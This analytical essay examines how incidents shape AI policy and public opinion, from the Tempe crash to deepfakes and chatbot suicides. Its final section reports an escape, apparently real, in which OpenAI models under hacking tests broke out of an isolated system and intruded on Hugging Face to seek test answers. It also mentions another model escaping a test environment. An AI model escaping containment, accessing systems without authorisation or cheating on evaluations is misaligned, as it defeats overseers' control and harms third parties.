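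Shariff and colleagues drew their reasoning from psychology. People think a risk is greater when examples come easily to mind or provoke strong feelings, and they lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes a similar mistake. An overreaction could slow or stall the technology if consumers refused to ride, if politicians passed "suffocating restrictions", or if juries awarded damages the business could not afford. Shariff and colleagues gave no probabilities or dates. They wanted driverless cars to succeed, and suggested that governments might calm people with "fear placebos", meaning visible but inexpensive gestures.

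### A death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests. Eight days later Governor Doug Ducey, who had courted the industry with light regulation, suspended the company from testing in the state, as Korosec (2018) reported in *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*. The order applied only to Uber, and Waymo kept its cars on the roads around Phoenix and opened a paid taxi service there that December. California's new rules allowing tests with nobody in the driver's seat took effect two weeks after the death.

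AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) gives the results up to April 2018. Later results come from AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

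| AAA poll | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, the month after Tempe | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| January 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

In AAA's polls, fear of driverless cars rose by 10 points after Herzberg's death and had barely fallen a year later, so this reaction lasted longer than most that psychologists have measured. But fear never again got as high as it was in early 2017, before any driverless car had killed a pedestrian. It rose more between 2022 and 2023, by 13 points, although no accident in that period was as famous. The early polls were telephone surveys and the later ones used a mostly online panel, which may explain some of these changes.

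The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) shows a slow decline in trust. Drivers became less comfortable with the idea of fully self-driving taxis and trusted the technology less to prevent crashes. In 2025, 81 per cent were very or extremely concerned that a fully self-driving vehicle would malfunction. The researchers suspect that news coverage of robotaxis' mistakes contributed.

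Yet trust rose in systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. One of these is Tesla's Autopilot, which has a long record of publicised fatal crashes. Drivers can try such a system in their own cars and take over when it makes a mistake. Far fewer people have any experience of robotaxis. Batur and Pendyala of Arizona State University report that only about one in fourteen American adults had ridden in a self-driving vehicle by early 2026.

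Herzberg's death led to little new federal regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that the immediate cause was the backup driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's lax safety programme, according to Claims Journal's *Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash Prompts Call for Tighter Oversight* (2019). Arizona had done almost no monitoring. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's oversight committee had met only twice, and that officials told investigators the state had collected no safety information from the companies.

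The NTSB asked the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing and to evaluate each one. NHTSA left the assessments voluntary. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reported that only 23 of the 66 companies with permits to test in California had filed one, and that an NTSB investigator said some were "marketing brochures". NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still lists the lack of federal risk-management requirements for such tests as a safety problem. In June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated systems, but it loosened the order in 2025.

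Herzberg's death may have had more influence in Congress, where it helped to stop a bill on driverless cars. In September 2017 the House had passed legislation that would have let companies put up to 100,000 driverless cars a year on the road without meeting every existing safety standard. The Senate's version stalled in 2018. It was already in trouble because several Democratic senators had raised safety objections four days before Herzberg died, but her death made those objections harder for supporters to dismiss.

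### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said one reason was that Cruise had not initially shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but it admitted in 2024 that it had filed a false report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

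Waymo kept operating in the same city. AAA's polls show no rise in fear either, with 68 per cent of drivers afraid before the Cruise collision and 66 per cent three months after it. The DMV's complaint about the video also makes the case harder to interpret, because a company that had been frank about the same collision might have kept its permits.

In May 2026, videos appeared of Waymo cars driving through freeway construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides and updated its software in a recall that took six weeks (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that this incident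 involved no injuries or collisions. Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California's DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". To return, Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

The ban applied only to California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in every market, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its taxis kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week, *Fortune* reported in November 2026. *Fortune* also cited Waymo's own estimate that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

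Regulators acted within six days in this case because they already controlled Waymo's permit. They could also restrict one activity without taking a position on driverless cars in general. Arizona stopped one company after the Tempe crash, and California did the same after the 2023 collision. California has also changed its law so that, since July 2026, police can issue notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic rules. Police previously had no good way to do this when a car had no driver to ticket.

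Shariff and colleagues were right that the first pedestrian death would alarm people, but none of the three dangers they described has stalled driverless cars as a whole. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors charged the backup driver, not the company. Individual companies did worse. Uber sold its driverless-car unit in 2020, and Cruise's taxi service never recovered. A forecast of an accident's effects can therefore be wrong about the technology even if it is right about the company that caused the accident.

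### A strange chatbot and a fake president

In February 2023 Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, generated messages declaring love for a *New York Times* columnist and threatening users. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, then began to relax the limit within a week. No government passed a rule in response, and the episode soon became a joke, as *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* describes. Sydney had alarmed people without clearly injuring anyone, and no agency was responsible for chatbots that behaved oddly.

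A fake phone call the following year brought a much quicker response. On 21 January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid for it. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges.

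The FCC could act in 18 days because it did not need Congress. It had opened an inquiry into AI and automated calls in November 2023, and 26 state attorneys general had urged it to apply the 1991 law this way just before the calls went out. The harm was hard to measure, since Biden won the primary easily and nobody knows how many people the calls kept home.

### Sexualised deepfakes

In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that deepfake nude images of female students (realistic fakes made with AI) had apparently been circulating since the summer. The police never recovered the images. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, reconstruct what followed. Parents wrote to one another and demanded more from the school. A 14-year-old student who said she was one of more than 30 victims started a charity, and she and her mother lobbied lawmakers in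 Washington. New Jersey legislators promised a new law, and two members of Congress, one from each party, relaunched an existing bill.

New Jersey's law passed in April 2025. A different federal bill, the Take It Down Act, became law the next month, 19 months after the Westfield images came to light. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2. The Westfield case was only part of the reason. A similar case at a Texas school had prompted the bill's main sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, to act, and fake images of the singer Taylor Swift had caused an outcry in January 2024.

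Around the end of 2025, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised pictures of real women and children and post them on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission opened an investigation, and in February 2026 Britain brought into force a 2025 law that made creating such images a crime. xAI restricted Grok's image editing but kept the chatbot on the market.

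Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults between 23 March and 3 April 2026. They reacted more negatively to the Grok images than to anything else in the survey, and did so across the usual political divisions, but their opinions of Grok in general mostly followed their opinions of Musk. Because the pollsters raised the subject, the answers measure how concerned people were when asked, not how much the subject was already on their minds. The answers do suggest that few people will excuse the sexual abuse of children just because they like the company's owner.

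### Teenage suicides and companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI over his use of ChatGPT. The parents in both cases alleged that the chatbots contributed to the deaths. The companies contested this, and suicide rarely has a single cause.

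New York enacted the first of the state laws in May 2025, seven months after Garcia sued. It requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user, to have a procedure for responding when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. California passed a broader law that October. Operators there must also remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and people harmed by a violation can sue. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill in January 2025, so Raine's death cannot have prompted it, though his parents supported it. On the day he signed the law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children altogether.

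The companies also changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for people under 18 two months later. Even opponents of state AI regulation made an exception for children. When President Trump ordered officials in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws and propose a national standard, he specified that the proposal should not override state child-safety laws.

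These laws came from ordinary parents with a specific complaint, much as the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 followed visible harm to children. But these laws are narrow, and a rule about conversations with teenagers does little to control systems that can break into computers.

### Attacks that drew little response

Three cyber incidents before July 2026 had a much weaker effect on policy. GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the Chinese state hacking campaign that used Claude, led to little more than a congressional hearing. The breaches of Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities, received even less attention. The stolen records included those of domestic violence victims. On 1 July the security company Sysdig reported on JadePuffer, an extortion operation that it believed to be the first in which AI carried out an attack from start to finish. According to *What Makes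 a Warning Shot?*, even most people who work on AI policy missed the report.

One explanation is that nobody with authority stressed how serious the attacks were. Another is that the Mexican victims could not vote in American elections, and newspapers rarely published their names or photographs. A third is that hacking was already a crime in every relevant country, so officials could treat each attack as a police matter. The 1991 law on automated calls had given the FCC power over the technique itself, whereas laws against hacking punish the attacker, not the developer of the AI model.

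### The school in Minab

The role of AI in an incident can remain unsettled even when many people die. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The American military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by *Newsweek* in November, reports that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. *Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

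Each explanation implies a different remedy. If the intelligence was out of date, the military needs to check its target lists more often, and might make the same mistake without AI. If officers trusted the software too much, the military needs rules on human review. Legislators who want such rules cannot yet show that the rules would have saved the children.

Several people in Slingshot Strategies' survey had already, unprompted, cited the bombing of a girls' school in Minab as evidence that AI targeting was failing. But a plurality supported using AI to process targeting data in Iran, even though respondents leaned against AI in warfare when asked about it in general. They distinguished between AI that analyses information and AI that makes decisions, and it is disputed which role AI played at Minab.

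### What predicts action

Some of these incidents may have led to action because the public could identify the victims, the harm was of a familiar kind, and an official already had legal power over the product or conduct. Times in the table run from the event or its disclosure, except for Setzer, where they run from Garcia's lawsuit.

| Incident | Identifiable victims | Familiar harm | Existing power | Main response | Time |
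|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uber suspended in Arizona | 8 days |
| Sydney, 2023 | No | No | No | Microsoft's own limits | Days |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permits suspended | 22 days |
| Westfield deepfakes, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Little | Federal removal law | 19 months |
| New Hampshire call, 2024 | Few | Yes | Yes | FCC ruling | 18 days |
| Setzer's death, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Little | New York chatbot law | 7 months |
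| GTG-1002, 2025 | No | Yes | Over hackers only | Congressional hearing | About 1 month |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Britain and the EU | British offence in force | About 1 month |
| Mexican breaches, 2025–26 | Few | Yes | Over hackers only | No notable new rule | – |
| Minab, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No public findings by late November | – |
| JadePuffer, 2026 | No | Yes | Over hackers only | No notable new rule | – |
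| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Freeway bar | 6 days |

The best predictor of how quickly officials acted is whether they already had power over the product or technique. They had it in all five cases where they imposed a restriction or brought a rule into force within about a month, and two of those cases had no injured victim. Where officials lacked that power, named victims seem to have helped persuade legislators to create it, but that took seven months or more. The familiarity of the harm predicts almost nothing here, because every harm except Sydney's was familiar.

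Only the slower responses created new duties for a whole class of AI products. Four of the five quick responses restricted one company or applied an old law to a new technique, and the fifth relied on an offence in a law that Parliament had already passed. Like the comparison of industrial accidents, the table covers only well-known cases, scored with hindsight.

AI incidents with named victims, such as wrongful arrests, do not always lead to a response. Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. But Richards and colleagues found almost no other responses to incidents in which a government's use of AI harmed the public, even though the harm could be as serious as a year in jail.

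Richards and colleagues looked for such patterns in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports that contained 962 incidents in March 2025. Editors had tagged 48 of them as having received a response. The results seem to contradict the idea that having somebody to blame helps. Both the developer and the organisation using the system were unknown in 9.4 per cent of all incidents but in 29 per cent of those with a response. The share of each group that received one was therefore about

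(0.29 × 48) ÷ (0.094 × 962) ≈ 15 per cent

where both were unknown, and

(0.33 × 48) ÷ (0.45 × 962) ≈ 4 per cent

where a single known organisation had built and used the system. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws after anonymous deepfakes because victims had no other recourse.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because editors began tagging responses only in 2023, when deepfakes were becoming common, so many older incidents involving known companies were less likely to be tagged. The tags are also unreliable. The editors had set out to collect official statements volunteered by a developer or user, but only five of the 163 tagged reports were of this kind. Many of the rest recorded reactions from victims, celebrities or legislators. The figures may be evidence that anonymous deepfakes provoke public demands, but not that those demands succeed.

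*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, stresses the advantage of having an identifiable culprit. A few companies run identifiable fleets of driverless cars under government permits, so regulators know whom to contact. Thousands of anonymous people have copied the software for making deepfakes, and nobody can recall it. In the paper's data, reports of driverless-car incidents returned to normal within six to 12 months of the 2016 Tesla and 2018 Uber deaths, whereas deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in 2022 and stayed there. This is compatible with the previous finding, because an unknown culprit may increase demand for a law while making the law harder to enforce.

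### Why incident databases cannot give rates

It is tempting to use a database to estimate how dangerous AI is becoming, or how often incidents lead to rules. For danger, the difficulty is that

reported incidents = harms per use × number of uses × share of harms reported.

An incident database counts only reported harms. If reports rise from 10 to 40 in a year, each use may have become four times as dangerous. But people may instead be using the technology four times as much, or using it twice as much while journalists report twice as large a share of the harms. Abraham and colleagues warn that readers of such databases will often conclude that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

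California requires companies with driverless-car testing permits to report every collision within ten days, so the state's records can be compared with the AI Incident Database. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most four driverless-car incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so the database's counts accounted for only about 1.5 per cent (0.123 squared) of the variation in collisions.

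Abraham and colleagues also used each series to classify every month by whether incidents were rare, expanding or established. The two classifications agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, against 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was

(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06.

The number of incidents in the database stayed flat, and dividing it by the miles driven in California suggested a falling rate. That decline was not statistically significant, and the incident count still came from news reports.

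The second use, estimating how often incidents lead to rules, has its own bias. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and volunteers submit only a fraction of those, almost all in English. A few people have submitted hundreds of reports each, and one told Richards and colleagues about searching until new articles stopped adding anything or time ran out. Incidents that interest journalists are probably also more likely to interest legislators, so the share of recorded incidents that lead to a rule will tend to overstate the share of all incidents that do.

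Companies had filed more than 700 compulsory collision reports with California's DMV by the end of 2024. At least two of those collisions, one involving Pony.ai in 2021 and one involving Cruise in 2023, led the DMV to suspend a permit, which gives a rough base rate of about 0.3 per cent. Most of the other collisions were minor, and human drivers caused many of them, so the low rate is not a sign that the DMV was negligent.

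No comparable figure exists for chatbots or AI agents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report the most serious safety incidents to the state, but it does not make them publish how much people use their systems.

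## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion and the warnings that followed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced the kind of accident that AI safety researchers had been predicting for years. It had been testing its models' hacking skills internally when some of them escaped from an isolated computer system and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The attack injured nobody, and it was clear whose models were responsible. The incident is a better test of the warning-shot assumption than earlier AI incidents because people published forecasts of the reaction within days and pollsters had questioned Americans about AI shortly beforehand.

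### From July to December

OpenAI announced the attack ten days after it happened. Reuters, quoted by Platformer, dated the models' escape to 9 July and the attack to 11 July. On 16 July Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. It had told the police and suspected a leading AI company. OpenAI then confirmed that the models were its own, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A week later Hugging Face was still checking whether the models had reached customers' data, according to Longer Ramblings' essay *We have been warned*.

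Members of Congress reacted the next day. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. The law professor Klonick (2026) explains in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the bill would cover companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue and models that took at least $100 million of computing to train. These companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to slow or shut down their systems, or face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Two other representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a new version of a bill that critics had repeatedly sent back for revision. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that this bill would require developers to publish the case for their models' safety, report critical incidents and submit to audits.

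On 27 July more than 40 companies and other bodies, led by Nvidia, formed the Open Secure AI Alliance and promised to share defensive tools, Platformer reported. Its members were annoyed that Hugging Face had been forced to fight off the attack with Chinese models. The Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit what their models could do in cybersecurity, so those models were no help to Hugging Face, and the industry could now cite the accident as a reason to loosen that safety restriction.

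The second shock came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had helped to train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. CBS, the BBC and the *Guardian* all covered the warning. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also reported that Hubinger considered current models low-risk. In 2022 Hubinger had hoped that an incident would convince AI companies of the danger.

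### Did hype mislead legislators?

By late July, Klonick had sorted the reactions into three groups. Admirers thought the attack had happened because OpenAI's models were so good. They included Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, who called it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done it all autonomously. People who fear superintelligence were just as impressed by the models but much less pleased. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence. Many security specialists thought OpenAI had simply done its job badly. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", because OpenAI had admitted lowering the models' guardrails for the test.

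Klonick sides with the security specialists and builds an argument about regulation on their explanation:

1. OpenAI described its own failure as proof of how capable its models are, so the apology doubled as an advertisement shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this pattern "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself.
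2. Legislators who accept that description will try to control an overly powerful machine, for example with a kill switch.
3. A kill switch does nothing about what went wrong. OpenAI had turned off safeguards and set up its containment badly. It had no outside supervisor, no duty to disclose anything beforehand and no clear liability to the company its models attacked.
4. A bad rule is hard to replace once it exists, as anyone who has clicked through cookie notices on websites knows.

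Klonick would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal tests.

The third step is convincing because OpenAI did not notice the attack for several days, and a shutdown button doesn't help someone who doesn't know anything is wrong. The second step has less evidence. Lieu and Moran unveiled their bill one day after the disclosure, so they had probably drafted most of it before OpenAI chose its words. The bill also requires incident reports, according to Klonick, who puts them first on a list of better remedies.

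Klonick writes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", but this explanation may be too simple, because they also found and used a previously unknown software flaw. Longer Ramblings finds no comfort in either possibility, that OpenAI was careless or that models this capable are hard to contain. If OpenAI was careless, it can probably patch the problem, and people will take the warning less seriously until the company faces a harder problem. If the models are hard to contain, other companies will have the same accident. The evidence is mixed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the models were online for days before anyone intervened, which suggests poor monitoring. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had also escaped from a test environment, but its testers had told it to try, and it never broke into another company's systems.

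Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, was more worried that people would dismiss the attack altogether. After the columnist posted about it on the social network Bluesky, some people replied that it was a marketing stunt. The columnist wrote that this would be a strange way to advertise, since OpenAI's models had committed what looked like a crime against one of the company's own partners and the police were involved. Others replied that a model has no intentions, which the columnist thought mattered little to a company whose data the model is stealing. Others said the model was only imitating the hacker stories in its training data, but the columnist argued that if science fiction leads models to act it out, that is a reason for more concern.

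These are good answers to the people on Bluesky, but they mostly don't apply to Klonick, who accepts that the attack was real and denies that OpenAI staged it. The two writers disagree about whether OpenAI gained from how it told the story. Platformer doubts that any benefit could outweigh the damage to OpenAI from admitting that it had lost control of a model. One security specialist told *Forbes* that no business should trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if the cause was poor control. Neither side offers figures on customers or investors.

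It is also unclear how common the denial was, because nobody had counted. Longer Ramblings suggested that few people really believed the intrusion was a stunt, but one of its readers replied that nearly everyone on Reddit and Bluesky did.

The camps agree on more than their tone suggests, so people can apparently agree on how to respond to an accident without agreeing on what it meant. Longer Ramblings treats the attack as an obvious warning shot, but it asks for much the same things as Klonick, namely rules on how companies use models internally and a federal duty to report incidents, with a far lower threshold.

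### One usable comparison

All five recent surveys compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) found more Americans negative than positive about AI. These results show the level of opinion, but measuring whether the intrusion changed it requires asking the same question before and after 21 July, which only one series in the table below did.

| Pollster and answer | Earlier | Later | Spans 21 July? |
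|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 45% (March–April 2026) | No |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | No |
| Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | No |
| Annenberg: opposed to new data centres nearby | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | No |
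| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |

In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55 per cent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34 per cent expected more good. On 30 September, after both the intrusion and the resignation, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figures at 53 and 34. If both polls were simple random samples of the March size, 1,397 people, the margin of error for the change is

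1.96 × √[(0.55 × 0.45 + 0.53 × 0.47) ÷ 1,397] ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. The true change then probably lies between a fall of about six points and a rise of about two. Real polls are a little less precise than this, but a surge of ten points, like the one in fear of driverless cars after the Tempe crash, is very unlikely.

However, Quinnipiac's question about daily life could easily miss a rise in fear of losing control of AI. Learning that an AI system attacked a software company gives people little reason to expect more harm from AI in their own daily lives.

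The same September poll did ask about that fear. It found 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It is tempting to set this 73 per cent against the 45 per cent whom YouGov (2026) found concerned in the spring and to conclude that the summer's events frightened a quarter of the country. But YouGov had asked whether AI *will cause* the end of the human race, which is a much stronger statement. It also recorded 18 per cent as "not sure", whereas Quinnipiac had only about 2 per cent without an answer. Leaving out people with no opinion gives

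45 ÷ 82 ≈ 55 per cent for YouGov, and

73 ÷ 98 ≈ 74 per cent for Quinnipiac.

About a third of the gap can be explained without anyone having changed their mind, and the wording may account for much of the rest. Two older polls show how misleading such comparisons can be. A Yahoo News survey by YouGov in October 2025 found that 53 per cent of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. The poll that Jain discusses found 27 per cent eight months later, but fear of extinction probably hadn't halved in that time.

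YouGov's own results have barely changed. In April 2023 it polled 20,810 adults and found 19 per cent very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Three years later the figures were 18 and 27 per cent. Roser leaves out polls like YouGov's because anyone can sign up for its panel, and those who do may be unusual. That matters less when comparing two YouGov polls, provided the panel is unusual in the same way each time.

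Average concern can stay flat while opinion in different groups diverges. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals are concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the share of conservatives has hardly changed, at 44 per cent. In a poll from 18 to 21 September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The party gap was much smaller in Pew's June survey, which asked a different question, at 56 to 49 per cent. If worry about AI is becoming a Democratic cause, as worry about COVID-19 became, a later accident could push the parties further apart. These polls cannot show whether the events of July contributed to the split.

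### What moved opinion before July

The earlier waves show how much opinion shifts without a comparable accident. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that figure since. The rise came as ChatGPT spread, and ChatGPT seems to have alarmed more people than any AI accident has.

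The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the best baseline for measuring public reaction to the intrusion. The second wave of its survey ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, and 1,241 of the 1,320 respondents had also taken part in the first. Opposition to data centres in people's own area rose by 12 points in about four months, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, which was within the margin of error. People can see a data centre, hear about it at a town meeting and blame it for their electricity bill.

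A third Annenberg wave would need to show a fairly large change before anyone could attribute it to the intrusion. The margin of error for a change between two full waves is about five points, or just under four when the researchers follow only the people who answered both times. A three-point rise in demand for regulation would therefore not show that the intrusion had an effect, particularly as demand may already have been rising slowly. Individuals' answers also varied between the two waves, with correlations of only 0.64 on how AI will affect the country and 0.55 on local data centres.

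### Two shocks seven weeks apart

Coxon resigned exactly seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the September polls came after both events. Quinnipiac's figures therefore combine three things:

change since March = gradual drift + what remained of the intrusion's effect + the resignation's effect.

The left-hand side is about −2 points, and nobody measured the three terms on the right. All three may have been close to zero. The intrusion may instead have alarmed people in July, with the alarm wearing off by September. Alarm faded within weeks after most of the events that psychologists and Wikipedia researchers have followed. Or a steady improvement in how people feel about AI in their daily lives could have cancelled out a real effect.

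The two events also affected each other, so adding their effects together may be wrong in principle. An editor who had covered a runaway AI system in July had more reason to put a researcher's resignation on the front page in September. Readers who remembered the attack may have found the warning easier to believe. Quinnipiac's release describes the poll as "following recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could refer to either event.

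If pollsters had repeated a question in August, they could have separated the effects of the attack and the resignation, at least roughly. They could still run an experiment that randomly assigns people to read about the attack, the resignation or neither. This would measure how persuasive each story is now, but not how many people it reached at the time.

### Most people had not heard

The research company Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), most of them had not heard of the Hugging Face attack before their session, and many were horrified when they learned of it.

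The script for the July sessions used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Listeners who had treated future dangers as conjecture began comparing them to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

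This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Engagious published no percentages, and it also changed other parts of the script, adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Both rounds also took place after OpenAI's disclosure, although the company says that the full extent of the attack emerged only between them. The test therefore compares responses to two scripts rather than Americans' views before and after an accident.

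These groups still suggest that the attack had little chance to change public opinion, since most participants did not know about it. That fits the flat Quinnipiac figures better than the idea that people heard the warning and dismissed it. The results also complicate the theory that an incident matters when AI companies stress its importance, because a story about what a model had done persuaded conservatives after the executives' word had failed to. In September, 74 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

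Participants in the July sessions also supported six proposed policies, including government testing, incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

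### Concern without salience

In the spring, before the summer's events, YouGov found that 75 per cent of Americans already wanted more regulation of AI. After those events, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked about the pace, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

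All these figures measure concern, not salience. The June poll that Jain discusses, with 27 per cent of voters expecting extinction and 6 per cent ranking AI among their top two issues, shows how weakly the two are connected. A quarter of all voters expected extinction without ranking AI that highly, which leaves only about 2 per cent who did both. The share who ranked AI highly was therefore about

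2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7 per cent

among those who expected extinction, and

4 ÷ 73 ≈ 5 per cent

among everybody else. Rounding could erase even this small difference. In that poll, believing that AI would probably end humanity told one almost nothing about whether a person considered it a leading political issue.

If the summer's events had persuaded another 10 per cent of voters that extinction was likely, and these voters ranked AI as existing believers do, the share of them placing it among their top two issues would have risen from 5 to 7 per cent. Among all voters, the share would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points. To matter in an election, an accident would have to change how much people care about a danger they already believe in.

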